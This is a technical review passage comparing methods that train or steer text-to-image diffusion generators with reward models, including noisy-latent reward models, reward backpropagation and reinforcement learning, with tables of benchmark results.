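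Noisy scoring is attractive because it could provide a gradient at every step, but neither LRM's nor DiNa-LRM's gradient has been tested at every step. Liu and colleagues train generators with DiNa-LRM's gradient, but they apply it to the predicted clean latent, renoised to $t=0.4$.

### What can it mean to prefer one noise to another?

Two latents at $t=0.95$ look like static, and no annotator could choose between them, so a preference can only concern the images they may become. The natural score for a noisy latent is the expected reward of the clean latents compatible with it, as it was for the unfinished latents in *TDM-R1*. As $t$ approaches 1, the latent contains less information about the image, so the expected reward approaches the same value for every latent, and the probability that either of two latents wins approaches one half. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference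 Alignment* (2026) uses a definition of this kind and reports the highest accuracy at high noise among the latent reward models it compares.

Training on pairs of winners and losers doesn't quite estimate this expectation. Suppose the counting reward is used with a prompt for four cats. Latent A always leads to three cats, for a reward of 0.75. Latent B leads to four cats 60% of the time and to none otherwise, for an average reward of 0.6. A has the higher expected reward, but B wins 60% of the comparisons, so a model trained on pairs learns to prefer B. The two orderings agree if the uncertainty about the final reward is symmetrical and equally large for both latents. DiNa-LRM's formula fits that case exactly, with $2t^2$ as the variance of the unknown reward. This may be close enough for human preferences, but it may not be for a counter or a text reader, where an image can fail completely.

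The expectation also depends on which model finishes denoising the image. LRM and DiNa-LRM learn from noised dataset images, so they average over the dataset images that could have produced a given noisy latent. A generator in training may turn the same latent into a different image, and its output from that latent changes as training continues.

Rankings can change from one timestep to the next. Xian, He and colleagues (2026) treat this as a central problem in *Consistent Noisy Latent Rewards for Trajectory Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*. Their reward model uses the complete diffusion network, with learnable tokens for the preference task, and adds the network's denoising output to the preference score to keep it reliable under noise. Their training method scores sampling paths at several timesteps and checks for contradictions, so that a single misleading score doesn't decide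 which path wins. They report better results for images and video. However, some changes in ranking are legitimate, because a latent with a promising layout can still acquire a deformed paw, and its expected reward should then fall. Requiring agreement across timesteps guards against errors in the predictor, but it also discards pairs in which the late steps decided the outcome.

The score means something different with a deterministic sampler like the one in *TDM-R1*, because some starting noises then lead to better images than others. The expectation over compatible images is the same for every starting noise, so a predictor trained on noised dataset images would not learn to tell them apart. It would have to train on the sampler's own paths, as the surrogate in *TDM-R1* does.

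*Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains its predictor on complete sampling runs in this way. The predictor is a small convolutional network that takes the generator's cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the prompt influences each part of the image. When an object is going to be missing or malformed, the map for its word tends to be scattered early in the run. The network learns by regression, without preference pairs, to predict the finished image's ImageReward score. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on a test set of 5,000 prompts, at different points in a 25-step run.

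| Generator | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The prediction barely improves after the first fifth of the run. But a correlation across prompts reflects both the ability to recognise a hard prompt and the ability to recognise a bad start for a given prompt, and only the second would help an optimiser improve a latent. Cui and colleagues' selection experiment is a better test of that second ability. They ran ten starting noises for five steps each and finished only the most promising one. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 on SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 on FLUX.1-dev. This takes about 70 steps per image, which is enough to finish almost three images and pick the best with ImageReward itself.

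## How does the reward gradient reach the generator?

A surrogate's gradient guides the generator by changing either the generator's weights or the unfinished latent. When the sampler has dozens of steps, there are several ways to do this, which differ mainly in how many of those steps the gradient passes back through.

### Through the whole chain

Write one step of the sampler as $z_{k-1} = F_\theta(z_k, c)$, with $N$ steps numbered downwards so that $z_0$ is the finished latent. Every step uses the same weights, so the chain rule gives one term per step:

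$$\nabla_\theta R(z_0,c) = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial F_\theta(z_k,c)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{z_0}R(z_0,c).$$

The middle factor is a product of $k-1$ matrices, one for each remaining step, so small per-step effects compound. If every step stretches a small change by 10%, 49 steps multiply it by 107, and if every step shrinks it by 10%, only 0.6% of it remains.

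In 2023, Clark and colleagues computed the full sum with DRaFT, and Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues did so with AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. The obstacle was memory. Training Stable Diffusion on one image at a time takes about 20 GB, so storing the intermediate results of 50 steps would take about 1 TB. Training LoRA corrections instead of the full weights roughly halves this. Gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, brings it down to 15 GB but roughly doubles the computation per training step.

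With the memory problem solved, both teams found that training with the full gradient worked badly. AlignProp's generator collapsed within two epochs and produced the same image for every prompt. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient's norm exploded as it passed through more steps, and limiting the norm helped only partly.

DRaFT-K keeps only the terms for $k=1$ to $K$. Setting $K=1$, which differentiates only the last step, gave the best trade-off between reward and compute. DRaFT-LV refines this by adding a little noise to several copies of the finished latent, denoising each in one step and summing their reward gradients. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 and used 10% more compute. On the aesthetic reward, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than Black and colleagues' policy gradient.

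Sending the reward gradient through only the last sampling step is enough, even though that step just polishes detail, because all steps share their weights and a change learned at the end also alters the beginning. Clark and colleagues switched the trained corrections on for only part of the sampling run and found that they mattered in the early steps too. However, *Reward Score Matching* (2026) points out that truncating the gradient this way leaves every earlier step with no reward guidance of its own. That seems a poor way to teach a generator to draw four cats, because the early steps settle the layout.

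Prabhudesai and colleagues drew the number of differentiated steps at random between 0 and 50 for each update. They present this as a way to remove the bias of a fixed cut-off, but it seems to remove only part of it, because their formula doesn't compensate for how often each term is included. A step halfway through the run is included in about half of the updates, so it counts about half as much as the last step.

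### Through one late step

ReFL, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, introduced along with the reward model of that name, differentiates a single step but doesn't always pick the last one. The sampler runs without gradients to a random point among the last ten of its 40 steps. From there the generator jumps straight to a preview $\hat z_\theta$ of the clean latent, and the update follows

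$$\nabla_\theta\, r\big(D(\hat z_\theta(z_t, c)),\, c\big),$$

with $z_t$ held fixed. These updates alternate with ordinary denoising training, which slows overfitting to the reward.

The choice of steps is based on how previews scored at different points in the run. Every preview scored badly up to step 15. The good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones.

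Xu and colleagues also report that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. Yet ReFL restricted to the last step is the same algorithm as DRaFT-1, which slightly outperformed ReFL in Clark and colleagues' tests. The difference may come from LoRA, which limits how far Clark and colleagues' weights could move. With LaSRO, there is no need to choose which step to train, because the generator has only one or two steps and each receives its own reward.

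### Registers that read the generator

Predictors that score noisy latents avoid the long backward pass. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, released in August 2026, builds such a predictor inside the generator and uses the predictor's gradient for both training and steering.

The predictor adds 32 learnable tokens, called registers, to a frozen diffusion transformer. In the first 12 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the registers attend to the image and text tokens. The image and text tokens never attend to the registers, so the generator's output doesn't change. The registers reuse the attention weights of the frozen blocks, except for one new projection that forms their queries. A small attention module then combines the registers with averaged features from blocks 4, 8 and 12. For each reward, a separate head turns every register into a number and averages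 the 32 results.

The training labels come from two existing reward models, HPSv3 and ImageReward, which rank four images for each of 30,652 prompts. One head learns to reproduce each ranking from noised latents. The loss is DiNa-LRM's version of Thurstone's model.

The table gives pairwise accuracy on human preferences, in per cent. The latent models scored latents at $t=0.8$. PAVRM is a latent reward model first developed for video.

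| Model | Input | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Clean image | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 |
| ImageReward | Clean image | 65.2 | 74.0 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 65.3 |
| LRM (SDXL) | Noisy latent | 58.1 | 66.5 | 52.9 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| PAVRM | Noisy latent | 56.8 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 57.2 | 63.9 |
| Diffusion Probe | Noisy latent | 58.7 | 75.3 | 68.7 | 57.1 | 65.0 |
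| DiNa-LRM | Noisy latent | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.1 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| Registers, HPSv3 head | Noisy latent | 61.8 | 78.5 | 70.0 | 61.4 | 67.9 |
| Registers, ImageReward head | Noisy latent | 63.3 | 75.7 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 66.2 |
| Registers, sum of both heads | Noisy latent | 63.1 | 78.1 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 68.3 |

The registers beat the other latent models on three of the four test sets. Registers on FLUX.1-dev did better still, averaging 70.0%. In an ablation on SD3-Medium, removing the registers and keeping only the averaged features lowered the score by 4.0 points. The comparison with DiNa-LRM tests training data as well as design, though, because DiNa-LRM learned from HPDv3's human labels while the registers learned from HPSv3, which was trained on more data.

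The ImageReward head scores higher on average than ImageReward itself, even though its inputs are latents that are mostly noise. It shares registers with the HPSv3 head, so the features learned for HPSv3 probably help it.

### A target for every step

Since the length of the raw gradient $g = \nabla_{z_t}R(z_t,c,t)$ is arbitrary, the method keeps only its direction:

$$\hat g = \frac{g}{\mathrm{RMS}(g)},$$

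where RMS is the root mean square of the entries. When both heads are in use, it normalises each gradient, adds them and normalises the sum. This removes the scale problem, but it also means that a latent with almost nothing to gain gets as hard a push as one with a glaring fault.

Reward-Gradient On-Policy Distillation (RG-OPD) uses this direction to build training targets. Let $z^{\text{ref}}$ be the next latent that the original, frozen generator would produce from $z_t$. The target is

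$$z^{\text{tar}} = z^{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(z^{\text{ref}} - z_t)\,\hat g,$$

so with $\alpha = 0.3$ the correction is 30% as long as the sampling step. Each training round runs as follows:

1. Run the current generator for ten steps from fresh noise, without gradients, and keep the latents.
2. At each latent, compute the target with the frozen generator and the registers.
3. Train the current generator to move from that latent to the target, using the squared error over the first nine steps.

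Training treats the latents and targets as constants, so no gradient passes from one step to another. On SD3-Medium, $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.5 for $t > 0.2$. For smaller $t$, $\alpha$ is zero and the generator learns to reproduce the original model's steps, which should protect fine detail. The targets also limit how far the generator can move, since training stops changing it once it matches them.

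The table compares RG-OPD with other methods. Reward-Guided Sampling (RGS) applies the same correction during sampling, without changing the generator's weights. DiffusionNFT is a reinforcement-learning method that adds noise to finished images and trains the generator to denoise towards the good ones and away from the bad ones. MUSIQ is a network that rates image quality without using the prompt, and none of the methods used it for training.

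| Method | Reward optimised | SD3-Medium HPSv3 | SD3-Medium ImageReward | SD3-Medium MUSIQ | FLUX.1-dev HPSv3 | FLUX.1-dev ImageReward | FLUX.1-dev MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 8.55 | 1.18 | 73.2 | 9.89 | 1.14 | 72.9 |
| ReFL | HPSv3 | 10.84 | 1.34 | 67.0 | 12.00 | 1.34 | 56.8 |
| ReFL | ImageReward | 9.69 | 1.68 | 75.0 | 9.31 | 1.29 | 62.7 |
| AlignProp | HPSv3 | 11.20 | 1.47 | 68.1 | 11.83 | 1.24 | 59.4 |
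| Flow-GRPO | HPSv3 | 10.26 | 1.35 | 74.3 | 12.06 | 1.21 | 75.9 |
| DiffusionNFT | HPSv3 | 9.51 | 1.00 | 72.4 | 11.54 | 1.06 | 75.1 |
| RG-OPD | HPSv3 | 11.57 | 1.34 | 74.9 | 12.38 | 1.23 | 74.4 |
| RG-OPD | Both | 11.62 | 1.42 | 74.0 | 11.91 | 1.35 | 75.0 |
| RGS | HPSv3 | 10.70 | 1.35 | 75.0 | 11.03 | 1.21 | 73.3 |

On SD3-Medium, RG-OPD raised HPSv3 from 8.55 to 11.57 while MUSIQ rose slightly. ReFL reached 10.84, but MUSIQ fell from 73.2 to 67.0. Backpropagating through a pixel-space reward does not always damage images, since ReFL trained on ImageReward raised MUSIQ to 75.0 on the same generator. It also scored 1.68 on ImageReward, much higher than the 1.44 RG-OPD reached when trained on the ImageReward head. On FLUX.1-dev, ReFL lowered MUSIQ with either reward, while Flow-GRPO came close to RG-OPD on HPSv3 and beat it on MUSIQ.

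RG-OPD's clearer advantage over Flow-GRPO is speed. It reached the same HPSv3 scores with 14 to 33 times fewer GPU hours. Those figures cover the generator's training, but the registers must first be trained separately on about 120,000 scored images. Later tests of a faster Flow-GRPO suggest that the size of the saving also depends on which version of Flow-GRPO is used for comparison.

### Steering without training

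The idea of adding a gradient during sampling goes back to classifier guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, drew each new, slightly cleaner image from

$$x_{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x),\; \Sigma\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the ordinary sampling step, $p(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for the desired class $y$, and $s$ sets the strength. The formula comes from multiplying the step's Gaussian by the classifier's probability. If the log-probability is close to a straight line near $\mu$, the product is again a Gaussian, with its mean shifted by $\Sigma$ times the slope. A larger $s$ gives more convincing but less varied images.

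The drawback, as *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) noted, is that the classifier has to learn from noisy data, so an off-the-shelf one generally won't work. Methods that use an ordinary pixel-space reward get around this by scoring the preview $\hat z$. *RadAG* (2026) gives the standard rule for moving from noise level $t$ to a lower level $t'$:

$$z_{t'} = z_t + (t'-t)\,v_\theta + \lambda_t\,\nabla_{z_t} r(D(\hat z), c),$$

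where $v_\theta$ is the generator's predicted velocity, the rate at which the latent changes with $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the strength. The preview depends on the generator's prediction, so the gradient at every step has to pass back through the reward model, the decoder and all of the generator's blocks.

RGS avoids most of this by using $z^{\text{tar}}$ as the next latent and running the backward pass through only the registers' readout and the first blocks of the transformer. On SD3-Medium, $\alpha$ is 0.30 for $t > 0.8$, 0.05 from there down to $t = 0.2$, and zero below that.

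Sampling with the reward took 1.8 times as long as sampling without it, and peak memory rose only from 16.9 to 17.6 GiB. Guidance that decoded the latent and scored the resulting image with ImageReward took 4.1 times as long and needed 27.3 GiB. Correcting only the steps above $t = 0.8$ kept about 80% of the HPSv3 gain and took 1.34 times as long as ordinary sampling.

A control experiment replaced the reward gradient with an equally long push in the direction that the prompt already steers the generator. HPSv3 stayed at 8.50, compared with 10.70 for RGS, so the learned direction accounts for the reward gain. However, MUSIQ rose from 73.2 to 74.1 with the control and to 75.0 with RGS, so about half of the improvement in measured quality doesn't need the reward.

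RG-OPD trains the generator to make RGS's corrections by itself, but it scores higher than RGS, probably because its $\alpha$ is several times larger over the middle of the run.

### Stitching a reward model to the generator

The registers learn to read rewards with newly trained tokens and heads. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reuses the later layers of an existing reward model instead. Its method, StitchVM, passes a noisy latent through the first layers of the frozen generator, converts the features with a small stitching layer, and feeds them into the reward model partway up. To find the best place to join the two networks, it fits a linear map between many pairs of layers and keeps the pair with the smallest error. Short training then adjusts the stitching layer and the reward model's later layers to minimise

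$$\big(V(z_t) - r(z_0)\big)^2 .$$

The surrogate minimizes its training loss by predicting the expected reward of the clean images that could have produced the noisy $z_t$. A ranking loss only approximates this value. Training needs no preference labels, and it takes about 10 GPU-hours for a CLIP-based reward at 512 pixels.

HPSv3 keeps most of its accuracy when stitched. On HPDv2, it scored 85.5% on clean images, 84.5% on latents at $t=0.5$, 80.9% at $t=0.75$ and 75.7% at $t=0.9$. Around $t=0.8$, the stitched version is roughly as accurate as the registers' HPSv3 head, but it still has to run a 7-billion-parameter language model.

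For steering, StitchVM replaces the gradient of the preview's reward with $\nabla_{z_t}V(z_t)$. On SD3.5-Medium with HPSv2 as the reward, this cut the time per image from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds, a 3.2-fold speed-up, and peak memory from 56.4 to 26.0 GB. The HPSv2 score rose from 0.335 to 0.348, and the ImageReward score, which was not used for steering, rose from 0.96 to 1.22. With the aesthetic reward, the speed-up was 3.7-fold.

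StitchVM also trains the early steps, which DRaFT neglects. During training, it stops each sampling run at a random noisy latent, scores that latent with $V$ and differentiates through the last one or three steps before it. The table shows results for SD3.5-Medium after training on HPSv2 and a CLIP score together.

| Method | GPU hours | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-1 | 128.1 | 0.308 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
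| DRaFT-1 with StitchVM | 94.8 | 0.348 | 1.47 | 0.69 |
| DRaFT-3 | 128.0 | 0.329 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| DRaFT-3 with StitchVM | 100.3 | 0.347 | 1.47 | 0.71 |
| DiffusionNFT | 191.5 | 0.347 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| DiffusionNFT with StitchVM | 84.7 | 0.347 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Flow-GRPO-Fast | 122.2 | 0.348 | 1.44 | 0.65 |

The untrained model scores about 0.62 on GenEval, so DRaFT-1 made composition worse and the stitched version made it better. This supports the suspicion that training only the last step teaches the generator little about layout. The last row shows only a small speed advantage for using the reward gradient. A faster variant of Flow-GRPO, which doesn't use one, matched the best HPSv2 score in 1.3 times the GPU hours of DRaFT-1 with StitchVM. The gap is even smaller if the table leaves out the roughly 20 GPU hours needed to build two stitched models.

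### Routes that need no reward gradient

*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two options for a reward without a gradient: train a surrogate, or estimate the gradient from reward values alone (zero-order optimisation). It uses the second to avoid training.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion*, apply the zero-order idea to the noise. Their method takes a noise array $z$, makes three neighbours $m_i$ by moving in random directions $w_i$, generates an image from each and estimates

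$$g = \sum_i \frac{r(m_i) - r(z)}{\sum_j r(m_j) + r(z)}\; w_i .$$

The method biases the next round of neighbours towards $g$. After several rounds on the starting noise, it repeats a shorter search at six steps where the sampling path bends sharply.

With ImageReward guiding the search, FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score rose from 0.65 to 0.75. Generating many images and keeping the best gave 0.71 with the same 1,000 network evaluations. Each image took 218 seconds instead of 10.

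The method is better described as a clever local search than as a gradient method. At 1024 pixels, a FLUX latent has 262,144 entries, so the three random directions used to compute $g$ capture only about 0.3% of the length of the true gradient. The printed formula also has a flaw, because ImageReward can be negative, and a negative denominator would turn the search away from the better neighbours.

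Zero-order search is more attractive for one-step generators because each candidate takes a single pass. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) targets deterministic generators of this kind. Its method perturbs the input noise, weights each perturbation by the reward of the resulting image, and moves the noise along the weighted sum of the perturbations.

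Reinforcement learning puts reward values into the weights instead. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, start from a deterministic sampler, add noise at each step and adjust the drift so that the distribution at every noise level stays the same. The sampler then has step probabilities to work with. For a group of images from one prompt, the generator maximises the average over images $i$ and steps $k$ of

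$$\min\big(\rho_{ik}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{ik},\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $A_i$ is the image's advantage within its group and $\rho_{ik}$ is the new probability of the step divided by the old one. Clipping stops a single update from changing the probabilities too much, and the KL term keeps the generator near its original state. To save time, training uses 10 sampling steps, although the finished model uses 40.

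Flow-GRPO gives every step of an image the same advantage, whichever step deserved it. *DiffusionART*, from October 2026, takes a different approach. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, compute one direction for each prompt from its $n$ finished latents and their rewards:

$$G(c) \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)(z_i - \bar z).$$

The method normalises the reward gradient, adds it to the generator's velocity (measured from noise towards image) at every step the sampler visited, and trains the generator to match the result. A second update on the other half of the batch pulls the generator back in proportion to how far it has moved.

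DiffusionART in effect fits a new linear surrogate to each prompt, then discards it. With two images, $G(c)$ is the winning latent minus the losing one, which is the direction a linear surrogate learns from a single preference pair. $G(c)$ always lies in the span of the generated latents, so it has no leftover random weights to exploit. But it is the same for every latent of the prompt, whereas a deep surrogate can push a three-cat image and a five-cat image in different directions.

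The crude direction works well. On SD3.5-Medium, DiffusionART reached Flow-GRPO's final reward in 5 to 10 times fewer training steps on object composition, text rendering and PickScore. On FLUX.1-dev, it scored 0.97 on GenEval, compared with 0.85 for DiffusionNFT and 0.84 for Flow-GRPO-Fast. Wan and colleagues also found that DiffusionNFT is sensitive to settings that need tuning for each task, so its weak results against RG-OPD may partly reflect poor tuning. Nobody has compared RG-OPD with DiffusionART directly.

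### Which route suits which job

For a one- or two-step generator, the simplest choice is to differentiate through the whole chain, as LaSRO does. The gradient doesn't explode because it multiplies only a few matrices. RG-OPD and RGS are less useful here because there are few intermediate steps to correct, and *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* leaves few-step generators to future work.

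For a many-step generator and a neural reward model, computing the reward gradient at the noisy latent looks better than using DRaFT or ReFL, especially if the reward concerns layout. StitchVM is the less compute-intensive way to get this gradient when a suitable reward model already exists. DRaFT and ReFL are still reasonable for a quick experiment if someone monitors a quality measure separate from the training reward.

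The choice between training and steering depends largely on volume. RGS adds about 2.4 seconds to each SD3-Medium image, or about 660 GPU-hours per million images. At that volume, it makes sense to train the correction into the weights. Steering suits smaller jobs and users who want to change the reward or its strength between images.

Reinforcement learning is the safer default for many-step generators when the reward comes from counting cats or reading text in the image. It uses the exact reward, and DiffusionART and Flow-GRPO have strong results on such tasks, while RG-OPD's tests cover only preference models. StitchVM can't help directly, because a counting rule has no later layers to attach. Zero-order search also accepts any reward, but it takes several minutes per image, so it only makes sense for a few very important images.

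## What is gained and lost against pixel-space reward models?

StitchVM and the registers save memory largely because they avoid backpropagating through the decoder, and any latent reward model offers the same saving. However, such a model works with only one VAE and scores a compressed representation of the image instead of the image a user will see. This tradeoff is much more favorable for a long video than for a single image.

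### Memory and compute

A 1024 × 1024 RGB image has about 3.1 million values. SDXL's latent for the same image has 65,536, which is 48 times fewer, and SD3's has 262,144, which is 12 times fewer.

A latent reward model with a big diffusion backbone can easily take more compute than a CLIP-based scorer, even though the latent has 48 or 12 times fewer values than the full image. CLIP-based scorers first shrink the image, usually to 224 pixels square, which leaves about 150,000 values, fewer than an SD3 latent has. A large CLIP model then divides the smaller image into 256 patches, while SD3's transformer divides its latent into 4,096.

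Removing the decoder matters more. The last layers of Stable Diffusion's VAE decoder each output 128 numbers per pixel. For a 1024×1024 image, that is 134 million numbers per layer, about 2,000 times as many as the SDXL latent has. Backpropagation through a pixel-space reward requires storing or recomputing these arrays.

Liu and colleagues compared DiNa-LRM with HPSv3 as the reward for ReFL, which differentiates one late sampling step. In a single update of SD3.5-Medium on one 1024-pixel image, DiNa-LRM used 51.4% less peak memory, 71.1% less computation for the reward and 46.4% less for the optimisation phase.

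They also ran ReFL with each reward for 150 updates, using the same settings, a batch size of 256 and prompts from Pick-a-Pic. PickScore, which neither run optimised, rose faster with DiNa-LRM. PickScore takes pixels as input, so the improvement was still present after decoding. The two rewards have different scales, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because Adam, the optimiser, largely cancels differences in gradient size.

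These experiments change the reward model as well as the space it works in. HPSv3 is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, and DiNa-LRM uses only the first 12 layers of a 2.5-billion-parameter generator. Much of the 71.1% may come from the smaller network. A third run with a small CLIP scorer would have shown how much of it is due to the decoder alone.

The faster rise in PickScore is just as hard to explain. DiNa-LRM's backbone is the first half of the generator it was training, which may make its gradient easier to follow. Liu and colleagues also compared two latent rewards on SDXL, where DiNa-LRM raised PickScore more than LRM did. Neither needs a decoder, so the choice of reward model matters even when the space stays the same. Accuracy can't explain the result against HPSv3, though, because HPSv3 is more accurate than DiNa-LRM.

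Decoding takes a larger share of the running time when the generator is fast. Ding and colleagues timed a distilled video generator against its 50-step teacher. With one step, the diffusion network took 0.33% of the teacher's total time, and the whole process took 7.45%. Text encoding and decoding therefore accounted for about 96% of the generator's running time with one step, and about 55% with four. Someone who generates many one-step candidates and keeps the best would save most of that time by scoring the latents and decoding only the highest-scoring one.

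### Accuracy

The table gives the pairwise accuracy on human preferences, in per cent, that Liu and colleagues report. MPS is a CLIP-based scorer, and UnifiedReward is built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model.

| Reward model | Input | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Pixels | 62.7 | 79.4 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| MPS | Pixels | 66.4 | 83.3 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 70.5 |
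| UnifiedReward | Pixels | 63.8 | 83.1 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
| HPSv3 | Pixels | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 |
| DiNa-LRM, default | Latents | 60.3 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | Latents | 61.8 | 84.3 | 74.9 | 69.0 | 72.5 |
| DiNa-LRM, 20 layers | Latents | 61.9 | 83.4 | 75.4 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

HPSv3 leads the best version of DiNa-LRM by 2.1 points on average. Most of this comes from ImageReward's pairs, where it leads by 5.1 points. On the other three test sets it leads by 0.7 to 1.9. HPSv3's training data included older preference datasets, whereas DiNa-LRM learned only from HPDv3. DiT-Reward, which also takes latents, roughly tied with HPSv3 on the same data. So there is little evidence that using latents makes a reward model worse at predicting human preferences.

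Su and colleagues tested prompt matching separately from visual quality. They had each reward model choose between a correct and an incorrect caption for the same image, so the image's looks couldn't influence the choice. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | ImageReward pairs | Average of visual tests | Positions (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 68.5 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
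| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6 | 89.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

The older scorers perform close to chance on position and counting. HPSv3 is much better but still well behind an ordinary vision-language model. That model's score is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the picture is a good image of the caption.

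Su and colleagues attribute both this gap and HPSv3's drop on Winoground to erosion during preference training. They treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the model HPSv3 started from, but HPSv3's developers and Liu and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B. If that is right, some of the 12.9-point drop is the difference between two generations of Qwen. The erosion still seems real, because Su and colleagues also saw it when they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on preferences. Training fewer weights helped only slightly, and averaging the weights with those of the original model didn't help.

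Their remedy, CrossPairs, changes the data. Split the reward into a part that depends only on the image and a part that depends on how well the image fits the prompt:

$$r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c).$$

An ordinary preference pair has two images, so the score gap contains $a(x^w) - a(x^l)$, which is how looks can decide a pair. A CrossPair has one image $x$ with a correct caption $c^w$ and an incorrect caption $c^l$. The gap is then

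$$r(x,c^w) - r(x,c^l) = m(x,c^w) - m(x,c^l),$$

and the image-only part cancels. If the photograph shows four cats, for example, the wrong caption might mention three or five. Su and colleagues mixed about 37,000 such pairs with 120,000 ordinary ones.

The resulting 2-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% on ImageReward's pairs, close to HPSv3, and did much better on the visual tests. Using it to pick the best of 50 images from the one-step generator FLUX.1-schnell gave a GenEval score of 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model. With SD-Turbo, the scores were 64.5% and 62.4%. Reinforcement learning with the model gave similar gains. None of these experiments tested the model's gradient. CrossPairs never compare two images, so they only indirectly constrain how a change in the image affects the score.

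A latent reward model could train on encoded versions of the CrossPairs images, and would probably benefit. Liu and colleagues found that DiNa-LRM tends to score an attractive image with a small error above a plainer one that follows the prompt exactly, and they recommend combining it with a scorer that specialises in prompt matching. But a latent model starts from a backbone trained to remove noise, not to answer questions about pictures. For rewards such as counting cats, a pixel-space vision-language model looks like the safer choice until someone runs these visual tests on latent models.

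### One VAE or any generator

A pixel-space reward model can score the output of any generator, because every generator produces pixels. But a new VAE requires a new latent reward model, because different VAEs compress the same video into very different latents. Cheng, Ma and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method in *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains fast video generators with a latent reward.

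Two latent spaces can have the same number of channels and still be incompatible. SD1.5 and SDXL both use four channels, yet the SD1.5 version of LRM lowered SDXL's GenEval score. This failure is hard to notice because the software runs normally and returns plausible numbers.

A reward model can guide several generators that share its latent space. Liu and colleagues used the SD3.5-Medium version of DiNa-LRM to train SD3.5-Large, but they don't compare it with a reward model built on SD3.5-Large, so it is unclear whether the transfer makes the reward less effective. The transfer is still useful because each update takes less compute with the smaller backbone.

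A reward model trained on one generator's output can judge another's less accurately, even when the same VAE encodes both. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025), Mi, Yu and colleagues trained the video reward model PAVRM on clips from the generator Wan2.1 and tested it on clips from two others, Veo 3 and HunyuanVideo. It correctly classified 74.4% of the test clips as good or bad, compared with 85.6% for a version trained on clips from those two generators. The backbone accepts only Wan2.1 latents, so all the clips must have gone through the same VAE, and the drop comes from differences between the videos themselves.

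The drop also varies with noise. The Wan-trained version scored 70% on the cleanest latents and 81% on the noisiest. This fits the suspicion that latent reward models pick up fine traces of particular generators, which noise hides. Pixel-space models may well have the same weakness, but this test didn't include them.

The loss of portability is less serious if the preference data are still available. One can encode the same images with the new VAE and train again, as Liu and colleagues did for four generators. Stitching takes only about 10 GPU-hours for a CLIP reward. Decoding each latent and re-encoding it with the old VAE instead removes the whole advantage, because the gradient must pass through a decoder and an encoder.

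### Fine detail

In favour of LaSRO, Jia and colleagues argue that learned compression keeps more useful information than resizing. Shrinking an image from 1024 to 224 pixels merges about 21 pixels into one, so letters 14 pixels tall end up 3 pixels tall and unreadable. A VAE learns to reconstruct the full-size image, so its latent is more likely to retain the letters' shapes. The argument is strongest against CLIP scorers, because Qwen2-VL and similar models accept larger images and needn't shrink them as much.

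LaSRO can't learn to judge such letters from ImageReward, though, because ImageReward's labels come from shrunken images. DiNa-LRM has a better chance of learning this because people labeled its training images, over 80% of which kept their original resolution.

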